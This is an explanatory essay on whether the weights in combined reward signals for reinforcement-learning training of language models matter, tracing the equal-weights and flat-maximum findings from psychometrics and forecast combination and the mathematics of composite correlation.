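# Why the weights in a combined reward signal may matter less than expected

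## The weighted sum of rewards and the argument that its weights matter little

A large language model produces text one piece at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Developers first train it to predict a huge body of existing text. Most then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable.

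Designers usually want a response to meet several criteria. An answer to a maths question, for example, should be correct, in a format that a program can read, and preferably not too long. The response gets a score on each criterion. The common way to combine these scores into a single reward is to multiply each by a chosen number, its weight, and add up the results.

There is rarely an obvious way to choose the weights. Research on prediction suggests that the choice may matter less than it seems to. Since the 1930s, psychologists and statisticians have found that equal or rough weights usually predict an outcome almost as well as the best weights do. A weighted sum of rewards has the same form as a weighted sum of predictors, but training a model involves several steps that forecasting does not, and extending the finding to rewards requires a separate assumption for each of those steps.

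### How several scores become one training signal

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response. The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, $\pi(y \mid x)$. If a response has scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ on $k$ criteria, its combined reward is

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_k r_k.$$

The $w$'s are the written weights, the numbers the designer assigns. A negative weight turns a criterion into a penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, gives a typical sum for models that reason step by step, with positive terms for the answer, the reasoning process and the format, and negative terms for unsafe content and length.

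The scores can come from different sources. A program can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests. A reward model, a second network trained on judgements of responses, can score helpfulness. For open-ended tasks, a judge model often checks the response against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria.

Such scores may be on different scales, with one criterion running from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 6. Standardization puts them on a common scale by subtracting the mean of each criterion's scores and dividing by their standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the mean. Every criterion then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the strict sense, "equal weights" means giving every criterion the same weight after standardization or a similar step. The correlation between two sets of scores for the same responses is the average of the products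 of their paired standardized scores. It is 1 if one set rises exactly linearly with the other, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls exactly linearly as the other rises.

Many current recipes train with GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, and the algorithm turns each response's reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

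This is standardization again, within the group of $G$ responses to one prompt. The update makes a response with a positive advantage more probable and one with a negative advantage less probable, by an amount that grows with the size of the advantage. With several criteria, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out, the usual practice is to add up the rewards first and then apply GRPO to the total. (They propose standardizing each reward separately instead.)

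Suppose the policy writes four responses to one maths question, and each gets a score for correctness and a score for brevity.

| Response | Correctness | Brevity | R, weights 1 and 0.5 | Advantage | R, weights 1 and 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.2 | 0.35 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.18 | 1.6 | 1.27 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.62 | 1.0 | −0.12 |
| D | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.30 | 0.4 | −1.50 |

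With weights of 1 and 0.5, the mean reward is 0.775 and the standard deviation is about 0.44, so response A's advantage is (1.1 − 0.775)/0.44, or about 0.73. Under GRPO, only the ratio of the weights matters, because multiplying both weights by ten would multiply every reward, the mean and the standard deviation by ten and leave the advantages unchanged.

Many recipes also charge the policy for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$. This is the KL penalty, and with it training aims to maximize

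$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable the response is now than it was at the start. The strength of the charge is $\beta$. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, set out, the best policy under this objective has a simple form,

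$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If two responses start out equally probable and one has a reward higher by $\beta$, that one ends up about 2.7 times as probable as the other. A smaller $\beta$ therefore means more optimization pressure, which pushes the policy further towards high reward. Developers differ on how much they want the KL penalty to restrain training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for general reasoning models, drops the penalty entirely.

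### Where the weights come from in practice

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning model, uses a very simple sum of rewards. The first version of the model, R1-Zero, was trained with an accuracy reward, which checks the final answer or runs the code, and a format reward, which checks that the reasoning sits between the designated tags. The developers added the two "with the same weight". They sampled 16 responses per question. The KL penalty was very light, because $\beta$ was only 0.001 and the developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. R1-Zero tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so for the full R1 they added a third reward, the share of words in the target language, directly to the total. This slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because people found the result more readable.

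Rewards based on rubrics have many more weights. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts, with an average of 7.5 items per rubric. The model labelled each item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the researchers set the weights for these labels by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They phrased pitfalls positively, so a response earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake. In the weighted-sum version of the method, the reward is the total weight of the items the response satisfies divided by the total weight of all the items.

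One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the safe initial dose is about 150. The rubric has two Essential items, three Important, one Optional and one Pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. A response that satisfies every item except the Essential one on recommending the safe dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. If all seven items counted equally, it would score 6/7, or 0.86, so the hand-set weights lower this response's score by about 0.05.

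Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, trained a therapy chatbot on conversations with simulated patients. Their reward adds the ratings for nine therapeutic skills, each rescaled from 0–6 to 0–1 and given a weight of 1. It then subtracts 0.1 for each of four kinds of safety violation, such as failing to address a crisis. They used ablations, trial runs that change one ingredient at a time, to help set the penalty. Under this formula, one extra point on a skill's original scale adds about 0.17, which more than offsets the penalty for a safety violation.

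Other recent papers choose their weights in similar ways. *CLR-voyance* (2026), on clinical decision support, adds its rubric, format and tag rewards with weights of one. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model to write research reports, splits its format reward among three checks with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives its rubric reward the largest weight on the grounds that it carries the main signal. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026), which trains tool-using agents to act safely, scores four dimensions of behaviour with weights between 0 and 3, selected through an ablation study and set separately for harmful, sensitive and harmless tasks. None of these papers estimates its weights from data the way a statistician fits a regression, which would be worrying if the exact values mattered a great deal.

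### What it would mean for the weights to matter

The claim that weights matter, or that they don't, can mean three different things. The weakest meaning is that changing the weights changes the scores. In the example above, raising the weight on brevity from 0.5 to 1 changes every total, as expected. The useful measure is the composite correlation, which shows how closely the old and new totals agree. It is the correlation, over a set of responses, between two combined rewards that differ only in their weights. For the four responses it is 0.94, which is high given that correctness and brevity themselves correlate at about −0.5 in this group.

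Changing the weights could also change which response ranks first, but in this example Response B leads under both weightings. It would keep its lead until brevity counted two and a half times as much as correctness, when C, which is short and wrong, would overtake it. Some research on reward design studies how rewards rank responses. For example, *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a combined reward puts a whole group of candidate responses in the right order.

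A developer ultimately cares whether the trained model behaves differently, and neither of the other two measures settles that. Although all four responses keep their rank under the new weights, the advantage of A, which is correct but long-winded, falls by half, and the push against C nearly vanishes. Such differences may cancel out or accumulate over thousands of updates, and a table of four responses can't show which.

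### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that the weights matter little starts from agreement between scores and concludes that the trained model will behave equally well whichever weights are used. It needs six premises, which the following sections test in this order.

1. Differently weighted sums of the same criteria agree closely. This is the part that comes most directly from the prediction literature. For any two reasonable sets of weights, the composite correlation should be near 1. "Reasonable" does some work here, since a weight of zero, or one with the wrong sign, is also a choice of weights.

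2. Agreement over ordinary responses carries over to the best ones. A correlation averages over all the responses in a set, including the many that nobody would want. Training concentrates on the top: in the formula for the best policy, reward sits in an exponent, so a disagreement about two excellent responses can count for far more than a disagreement about two poor ones. The argument needs the weightings to agree there too.

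3. The written weights are the ones applied. The influence that a criterion actually has on the training signal, its effective weight, also depends on how widely its scores spread, how they correlate with the other criteria, and what normalization the algorithm performs. Fan and colleagues give a simple version of the point. If a judge's scores differ by $\Delta_k$ on average between responses that satisfy criterion $k$ and responses that don't, then satisfying it counts for $w_k \Delta_k$ in the total, rather than $w_k$. The "same weight" in *DeepSeek-R1* and the weights of one in *CLR-voyance* are written weights on raw scores. They may or may not be equal weights in the statistical sense. If the two kinds of weight come apart, a designer who makes a modest change on paper may be making a large one in practice, or none.

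4. Similar rewards train similar behaviour. A forecast ends with the score. In training, the score changes the policy, and the changed policy writes the next batch of responses, which then get scores in turn. R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps. For the argument to go through, two rewards that start out nearly indistinguishable have to lead to policies that are also nearly indistinguishable, at whatever optimization pressure the developer applies.

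5. Each criterion is relevant, correctly signed and well measured. The prediction finding always came with this condition. *The robust beauty of improper linear models*, a short forum post on that research, describes models that weight every variable by +1 or −1 and still often outperform experts, and then stresses that experts had chosen the variables and knew in which direction each one pointed. For a language model the criteria are usually proxies, measurable scores that stand in for what the designer wants, and another language model may have written them. Some developers screen them. Huang and colleagues dropped two of the eleven skills on their rating scale because human raters did not agree on them well enough.

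6. Only the total matters, not each criterion separately. A weighted sum allows trade. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation: a response that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward on easier ones, as the bicarbonate answer does when it keeps 0.81 of the reward without recommending a safe dose. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning, describes a reward with correctness as one term among five, in which a response collects its efficiency points whether or not the answer is right. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) raises the related worry that many slightly positive scores can hide one disastrously low one. In a forecast of college grades nobody minds if a strong test score makes up for a weak essay, provided the forecast is accurate. The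 argument assumes that the designer of a reward can be just as indifferent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises against that indifference in the case of safety, which it would treat as a hard constraint wherever possible.

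## The evidence that equal weights predict almost as well as fitted ones

The finding behind the first premise came from practical work on selecting people. A university or an employer has several scores for each applicant and wants a single number that predicts how well the applicant will do. The standard tool is linear regression, which uses past cases to find the weights that bring the weighted sum of the scores closest to the known outcomes. Doing this by hand was slow, and psychologists soon doubted that it was worth the effort. J. P. Guilford wrote in 1936 that "weighting is not worth the trouble" (quoted in *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*, a history of the field by de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019). In 1938 the statistician Samuel Wilks gave mathematical support for this doubt by proving that sums of many positively correlated variables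 come out nearly the same under almost any positive weights. In 1959 Lawshe and Schucker compared regression weights with three simpler schemes, one of which added up the raw scores, and found no evidence that any of the four predicted better than the others.

### From expert judges to random weights

Meanwhile, psychologists were arguing about whether a formula could predict as well as an expert. In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl reviewed roughly 20 studies in which clinicians and formulas predicted the same outcomes, and the formula did at least as well every time. Later studies found that a regression model fitted to a judge's own predictions usually predicted the outcome better than the judge did. The psychologist Robyn Dawes at first thought this was because the model kept the judge's sound principles but left out the effects of things like headaches and boredom.

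Dawes then tested whether the judge's principles mattered. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), he recounts how a research assistant replaced the judges' weights with random ones. The predictors were already standardized and oriented so that a higher score meant a higher expected outcome. For each predictor, the assistant drew a number from a normal distribution and used its absolute value as the weight. The assistant built 10,000 such models for each data set. On average, they did about as well as the models of the judges, which Dawes wrote "surprised hell out of me". Models with equal weights did even better.

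Dawes and Corrigan published the comparison in 1974, and *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the fullest version. Each entry below is a correlation between predictions and actual outcomes. For cross-validated regression, the researchers fitted the weights on one group of cases and tested them on another. The last column gives the correlation for the best weights in hindsight, which were fitted and tested on the same cases.

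| Outcome | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Cross-validated regression | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Illinois grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Oregon faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
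| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

In the psychiatric study, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 personality-test scores to try to predict whether each of 861 patients would later get a diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis. In the Illinois studies, 80 students at Illinois and 41 at Oregon predicted the grades of 90 first-year graduate students in psychology from 10 facts about each, including aptitude scores and peer ratings of extraversion. In the ellipse experiment, subjects learned from feedback to estimate a value that the experimenters computed from each ellipse's size $i$, eccentricity $j$ and greyness $k$ by the formula $ij + jk + ik$. No weighted sum of the three reproduces that formula exactly, but an equally weighted sum correlates 0.97 with it.

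Equal weights beat both the average judge and the average random model in every row, though the second result is mathematically guaranteed when all the predictors point the right way. There is less evidence against regression than the five rows suggest. The two Illinois rows differ only in their judges, which leaves four data sets for comparing weights, and only three of those have a cross-validated regression. Equal weights predict better than the regression in two of the three and clearly worse in the other.

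### The Oregon admissions case

The Oregon row became the best-known example. It covers 111 students whom the university's psychology department admitted between 1964 and 1967. In 1969 the faculty rated them from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). The predictors were each student's Graduate Record Examination (GRE) score, undergraduate grade average and the selectivity of their undergraduate college.

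The admissions committee's ratings of the applicants correlated 0.19 with the later faculty ratings. Regression weights fitted on half the sample reached 0.38 on cross-validation. Standardizing the three predictors and adding them with equal weights gave 0.48. Squaring these correlations shows that the three methods account for about 4%, 14% and 23% of the variation in faculty ratings.

Equal weighting requires standardized variables. Dawes compares an applicant with a GRE score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 to one with 680 and 3.7. The raw sums are 753.3 and 683.7, so grades would hardly count. He calls equal weighting of such raw numbers "nonsensical" and regrets that the 1974 paper did not spell this out.

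The committee's 0.19 is unreliable. Its rating scale changed from year to year, so only 23 of the 111 students could be included in that comparison, and a correlation from 23 people has a standard error of about 0.2. The committee had also already admitted all the students, which narrows the range of scores and makes any prediction harder. Even the gap between 0.38 and 0.48 could plausibly be due to chance in a sample of this size. The case illustrates the finding well, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

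### Two claims that often get merged

People cite these results for two claims that need different evidence. The first, known as the flat maximum, is that performance barely falls when the weights move away from their best values, so equal weights would predict almost as well as the true weights even if we knew them. The second is that equal weights avoid the errors regression makes when it estimates weights from a sample. In a small sample, those errors can reduce accuracy more than treating unequal weights as equal does.

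Equal weights predict almost as well as the best weights in hindsight, which is an example of the flat maximum. The gap is 0.06 for the Oregon ratings, 0.09 for the Illinois grades and zero for the ellipses. The true losses are probably smaller, because weights fitted and tested on the same small sample look better than they are.

The psychiatric data are the exception, with equal weights lowering the correlation from 0.46 to 0.34. With 861 patients, little of that difference can be due to chance. A likely reason is that psychosis is associated with higher scores on schizophrenia and paranoia but lower scores on depression, while people in distress tend to score high on all three.

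In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) first argues that equal weights predict almost as well as even the correct population weights, regardless of sample size. He adds that equal weights have a further advantage on new cases because chance patterns and outliers in the original sample cannot distort them. Edward Cureton had described the same problem in 1951, writing that regression "fits the errors as well as the systematic trends in the data".

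The size of the estimation problem is easy to work out in a simple case. Take $k$ uncorrelated, standardized predictors with true weights $\beta_j$, a sample of $n$ cases, and an outcome of which the predictors leave a variance of $\sigma^2$ unexplained. Fitting $k$ separate weights adds about $k\sigma^2/n$ to the average squared error on new cases. Fitting a single common weight adds only $\sigma^2/n$, plus a penalty for ignoring the real differences between the predictors. So the common weight predicts better when

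$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} (\beta_j - \bar\beta)^2 < \frac{(k-1)\,\sigma^2}{n},$$

where $\bar\beta$ is the average of the true weights. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, put the same condition in words: equal weights can win when the estimation error is larger than the true differences in importance.

With 10 predictors, 90 cases and 64% of the variance unexplained, roughly the Illinois situation, the right-hand side is 0.064. Equal weights would then tie with regression even if the true weights averaged 0.17 and typically ranged from 0.09 to 0.25, with some predictors mattering nearly three times as much as others. With 861 cases, the standard deviation of the true weights at which the two methods tie would drop from 0.08 to under 0.03.

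Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression weights need 15 to 20 observations per predictor before they predict new cases better than equal weights. The exact number depends on how predictable the outcome is and how the predictors correlate. His table fits the rule quite well. In the Illinois data, with 9 students per predictor, equal weights predict slightly better. In the psychiatric data, with 78 patients per predictor, regression weights predict better, and their accuracy doesn't drop on cross-validation. Half the Oregon sample gives about 18 observations per predictor, which is within the rule's threshold range.

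In his 1972 paper, Dawes called the cases where equal weights beat regression "anomalous" and blamed them on too few observations per predictor. He advised using regression whenever a reasonable sample with known outcomes existed, which is a much more modest position than the one people often attribute to him.

### The same result in economics and finance

Economists met a similar problem when combining several forecasts of next quarter's growth. In 1969 Bates and Granger showed how to compute the weights that minimize the expected squared error from the variances and covariances of the forecasters' past errors. In practice, the plain average repeatedly predicted better. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, used data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country. Their most successful combinations, such as the mean, were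 the ones that responded least to how well each forecast had done recently. They named the finding that "simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods" the forecast combination puzzle (quoted in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, 2015).

The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) finds the pattern repeated over decades of studies and forecasting competitions. Most of the explanations it surveys centre on error in estimating the weights, as in Smith and Wallis (2009), *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. The review also notes that fitted weights become out of date if the economy changes between the period used to fit them and the forecast period, while a plain average is less affected.

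Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, points out that estimation error alone can't explain the puzzle. The possible gain from optimal weights must also be small, or it would outweigh the error. This is another instance of the flat maximum. If all forecasters are equally accurate, their errors never correlate negatively, and no optimal weight is negative, averaging raises the mean squared error by at most 11% with three forecasts and 25% with four, compared with optimal weights.

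He then took 9,015 groups of three forecasters from a survey of professional forecasters of US growth. For each group, he fitted weights on the first two thirds of their shared record and tested them on the rest. The fitted weights necessarily did better on the first part, but the plain average did better on the later part in about 64% of the groups.

Elliott also shows how averaging can go badly wrong. Suppose that four of ten forecasters make independent errors and the other six all make the same error. In one such case, it is best to ignore the six, and the plain average has more than twice the squared error of the best combination. How well equal weights work depends on which forecasts are included, since averaging six near-copies counts one opinion six times. Elliott gets some protection by trying the average of every subset of forecasts and keeping the best. This was the worst of three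 methods in only 12% of the groups, against 29% for the full average and 59% for fitted weights.

Investors face a similar choice when they divide money among assets. Harford (2026) reports in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal estimated an optimized split would need about five centuries of data to reliably beat an equal split across 50 assets. Andreas Graefe replaced the fitted weights in nine published models of US elections with equal ones. This cut the error by an average of 4% over ten elections, according to a summary that Andrew Gelman reproduced in a blog post, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*. A single equal-weights model that pooled the variables of all nine cut the error of the most accurate original by 29%, so the choice of variables mattered far more than their weights.

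Newer methods have only partly resolved the puzzle. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network to combine two forecasting models, and the network beats their plain average in only about 49–59% of cases, depending on the data set. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) finds that equal weights do well on average, but that there is no limit to how badly they can do in a single case. Weights based on recent accuracy improved on equal weights in that study, though they stayed close to equal almost everywhere and moved away only where one forecaster was clearly better.

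Some economists doubt the usual explanation. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that when combinations are produced in the standard way, estimating the weights adds no first-order noise to the comparison. On this account, the noise comes from estimating the underlying forecasting models, and it can easily hide even large differences due to the weights. If that is right, some ties between equal and fitted weights occur because the tests are too weak to separate them, and these ties are weaker evidence for a flat maximum than they appear to be.

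### Regularization and large samples

A statistician might object that Dawes compared equal weights with a weak method, since ordinary regression does badly with little data. Ridge regression and the lasso are forms of regularization that penalize large weights, which adds some bias but reduces noise. The statistics blog Minimally Sufficient raises this objection in its notes on a 2004 paper by Dana and Dawes, *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction*. That paper made the old rule stricter, advising social scientists to avoid regression weights unless they had more than 100 observations per predictor or very little error. The blog's author replies that equal weights are just an extreme form of regularization, with no noise because they don't depend on the data, and that someone with more data should use it to adjust the weights.

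This correctly explains why equal weights win in small samples, and it undercuts the idea that they are the best method available. But a regularized regression also needs a value to pull its weights towards, and zero, the usual choice, is not always best. De Rooij and colleagues rewrote the regression with one term for the sum of all predictors and separate terms for each predictor's departure from the average. They penalized only the departures, so a heavier penalty brings the model closer to equal weights. They tested this on a questionnaire about how people regulate their emotions, using nine subscales to predict depressive symptoms. Pulling the weights towards equality lowered the prediction error. Gelman had suggested a similar idea in his post but didn't test it.

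Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a larger test in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*. They forecast how far US shares would outperform Treasury bills, using 13 predictors over 1996–2019, and used the data to choose the mix of equal and optimized weights. For forecasts one month ahead, where noise is much larger than the signal, the mix was close to fully equal and forecast better than either equal or optimized weights alone. At horizons of 12 and 24 months, a version of the optimized weights forecast best. Equal weights therefore look like a good starting point that should be changed when there is enough evidence, and how soon to change them depends on the amount of noise.

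Large samples also weaken the case for equal weights. Wainer would still use them because he considers the loss small, while Einhorn and Hogarth, whose 1975 analysis he cites, would not use them once a large sample shows that the true weights differ. Both sides accept that the advantage of avoiding estimation error disappears as data accumulate, but they disagree about how much accuracy is lost by using weights other than the best ones.

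### What carries over to hand-set rewards

Most of the claim about estimation error does not apply to rewards, because hand-set weights, like those in *Rubrics as Rewards*, contain no sampling error that equal weights could avoid. The small-sample results in which equal weights beat regression are therefore no reason to prefer equal weights to a considered guess, or to think that the guess does little harm.

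The claim is somewhat persuasive when developers choose weights by trial runs. *RUBAS*, for example, has 12 weights. Each observation in an ablation study is a whole training run, and few developers can afford 15 or 20 runs per weight. With only a handful of runs, the best setting may have come out ahead partly by luck. Learning weights from people's preferences between responses is closer to ordinary regression, and there are usually many comparisons for each weight.

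Dawes considered a situation much like the reward designer's. An admissions committee might want to predict what he calls "professional self-actualization", which nobody can define precisely or measure in time. The committee still knows that test scores, grades and letters of recommendation probably predict it. Dawes suggests adding them up, and Wainer also holds that equal weights work when no outcome measure exists. Neither could show this directly, because every correlation in Dawes's table depends on an outcome that someone eventually measured.

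Only the flat maximum still applies to hand-set rewards, and part of it can be checked without measuring an outcome. If two sets of weights give nearly the same totals, they must predict any outcome nearly equally well, even one that nobody can measure. Wilks's 1938 paper addresses this case, weighting "when there is no dependent variable".

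## Why differently weighted sums agree

Two weighted sums of the same scores can differ only because of their weights. How closely they agree depends on the weights and on how the criteria correlate.

### The composite correlation

Suppose that two designers use the same $k$ criteria, with standardized scores $z_1, \dots, z_k$. One chooses the weights $a_1, \dots, a_k$ and the other $b_1, \dots, b_k$, so their totals for a response are $A = \sum a_i z_i$ and $B = \sum b_j z_j$. To find the covariance of $A$ and $B$, multiply out the two sums and average over the responses. Each term contributes $a_i b_j$ times the average of $z_i z_j$, which for standardized scores is simply the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between criteria $i$ and $j$. If $\Sigma$ is the table of all these correlations, with 1s on its diagonal, the covariance is

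$$a^\top \Sigma\, b = \sum_i \sum_j a_i b_j \rho_{ij}.$$

The variance of each total is the same expression with one designer's weights in both places. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the composite correlation:

$$\text{corr}(A, B) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a \; \cdot \; b^\top \Sigma\, b}}.$$

If the criteria are uncorrelated, the correlation between two weighted sums is the cosine of the angle between their weights, treated as vectors. For two criteria, weights of 3:1 and equal weights give a correlation of (3 + 1)/(√10 × √2), or 0.89. For 5:1 it is 0.83. McClelland (1978) works out both cases in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, along with the extreme case in which all the true weight is on one criterion. The correlation is then 0.71, the lowest that equal weights can have with any non-negative weighting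 of two uncorrelated criteria.

How closely the sums agree also depends on the correlation between the criteria. If two criteria correlate at 0.5, a sum weighted 3:1 correlates at 0.96 with an equally weighted one, because the criteria partly measure the same thing. If the criteria correlate at −0.5, the agreement drops to 0.76. Negative correlations are a concern for rewards because McClelland expects them among the options on the Pareto frontier (see the next section).

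Correctness and brevity also had a correlation of about −0.5 across the four maths answers in the first section, yet the two weighted sums had a correlation of 0.94. The sums agreed this closely because brevity varied less than correctness. On standardized scores, the designer's change from 2:1 to 1:1 was a change from 3.4:1 to 1.7:1, and the angle between those two weightings is about half the angle between 3:1 and 1:1.

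Equal weights can agree closely with the true weights and still do worse than putting all the weight on the more important of two criteria. McClelland calculates that, with uncorrelated criteria, this happens once the true ratio passes about 2.4:1. At 3:1, the main criterion alone has a correlation of 0.95 with the correctly weighted sum, compared with 0.89 for equal weights.

### Why the loss starts small

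It may seem odd that tripling one of two weights costs so little. The explanation is that at the top of any smooth curve the slope is zero, so the first step away from the best point costs almost nothing and the loss then grows roughly with the square of the distance. If $w^*$ is the best weight and $\delta$ the error in it, performance near the top is

$$f(w^* + \delta) \approx f(w^*) - c\,\delta^2,$$

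where $c$ measures how sharply the curve bends. Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. The cosine behaves in the same way: weights that are 10 degrees off lower the correlation by 1.5%, 20 degrees by 6% and 40 degrees by 23%.

The psychologists von Winterfeldt and Edwards gave a general treatment of "flat maxima" in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (1973). They wrote that the idea "has been rediscovered, with dismay, perhaps a dozen times". It dismayed experimenters because, since the mid-1950s, many perception researchers had paid their subjects for good answers, assuming that money would make them respond in the best possible way. When the maximum is flat, a subject can respond quite differently from that and earn nearly as much.

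One of their examples is a subject who has to judge which of two objects is brighter and earns one cent for each correct answer. The subject forms some probability that the first object is brighter, and answers "the first" whenever that probability is above a cutoff $p$. If all probabilities come up equally often, the average earnings are

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + p - p^2 \text{ cents.}$$

The best cutoff is ½, which earns 0.75 cents. A cutoff of ¼ or ¾ earns 0.69, a loss of only about 8%. But a subject who ignores the objects and flips a coin earns 0.5 cents, so the worse cutoff loses a quarter of what paying attention could add. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards themselves warn that a percentage loss should be judged against what flipping a coin would earn.

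For a weighted sum of predictors, the exact loss is easy to write down. If $\beta$ holds the true weights and $a$ the weights in use, the squared error rises by

$$(\beta - a)^\top \Sigma\, (\beta - a).$$

Wainer illustrates this with a single predictor whose true weight is 0.9, so that it explains 81% of the variation in the outcome. With any weight from 0.8 to 1.0, it still explains at least 80%. Waller's *Fungible weights in multiple regression* shows that, with three or more predictors, every set of weights other than the best one belongs to an infinite family of sets that all predict equally well. So a designer who finds that two weightings perform identically can't conclude that the weights are similar.

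Insensitivity to the weights is a problem for a researcher who wants to find out how people weigh evidence, because many different sets of weights fit the data. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues that it benefits people building scoring systems, because they can choose whichever system is cheaper to build and easier to use. Its examples are systems for credit scoring and for predicting sudden infant death.

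### More criteria can help or hurt

With more than two criteria, the worst case gets worse. Suppose that every pair of criteria has the same correlation $r$. A single criterion has a covariance of $1 + (k-1)r$ with the equally weighted total, made up of 1 for itself and $r$ for each of the others. The total has a variance of $k$ times that amount. The composite correlation of equal weights with a single criterion is therefore

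$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}}.$$

This bound, which McClelland credits to Einhorn and Hogarth, is the lowest agreement that equal weights can have with any non-negative weights when every pair of criteria has the same correlation. For ten criteria, it is 0.32 if they are uncorrelated and 0.61 if they correlate at 0.3. These values are too low to guarantee that weights don't matter.

Wilks's theorem about many positively correlated variables leads to the opposite conclusion, but the two results are compatible. Each score can be split into a part that all the criteria share and a part of its own. The shared parts all pull the total in the same direction, so their combined variance grows with the square of the number of criteria. The separate parts partly cancel, so their combined variance grows only in proportion to the number. With many criteria, nearly all the variation in the total therefore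 comes from the shared part, which is the same under any weights. This argument fails in the situation that Einhorn and Hogarth's bound describes, where most of the weight sits on a few criteria and the separate parts cancel little.

The table compares the two. Its last two columns give the approximate agreement between two weightings whose weights vary as much as random draws between zero and some maximum.

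| Number of criteria | Worst case, uncorrelated | Worst case, correlated at 0.3 | Two random weightings, uncorrelated | Two random weightings, correlated at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Adding more uncorrelated criteria doesn't make randomly weighted sums agree more closely. Wilks's result comes from positive correlations among the criteria, and adding more criteria only strengthens the effect of those correlations.

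Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, found a convenient formula for the cases in between. He measures how unequal the weights are by $v$, their standard deviation divided by their mean. For uncorrelated criteria with equal variances, the squared correlation between the weighted total and the equally weighted one is exactly

$$\frac{1}{1 + v^2}.$$

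Weights of 3:1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so $v^2$ is 0.25 and the correlation is √0.8, or 0.89 again. When the criteria correlate, Rozeboom multiplies $v^2$ by $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the alpha coefficient, a standard measure of how consistently the items of a test measure one thing. For a common correlation $r$,

$$1 - \alpha = \frac{1 - r}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

With 20 criteria and quite unequal weights ($v^2$ = 0.5), the squared correlation is above 0.92 if the criteria correlate at 0.2 on average, and above 0.96 if they correlate at 0.4.

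The formula fits Dawes's results with random weights, which on average reached 81–88% of the accuracy of equal weights. Weights drawn his way have a $v^2$ of about 0.57, so the formula gives 80% for uncorrelated predictors and more for positively correlated ones.

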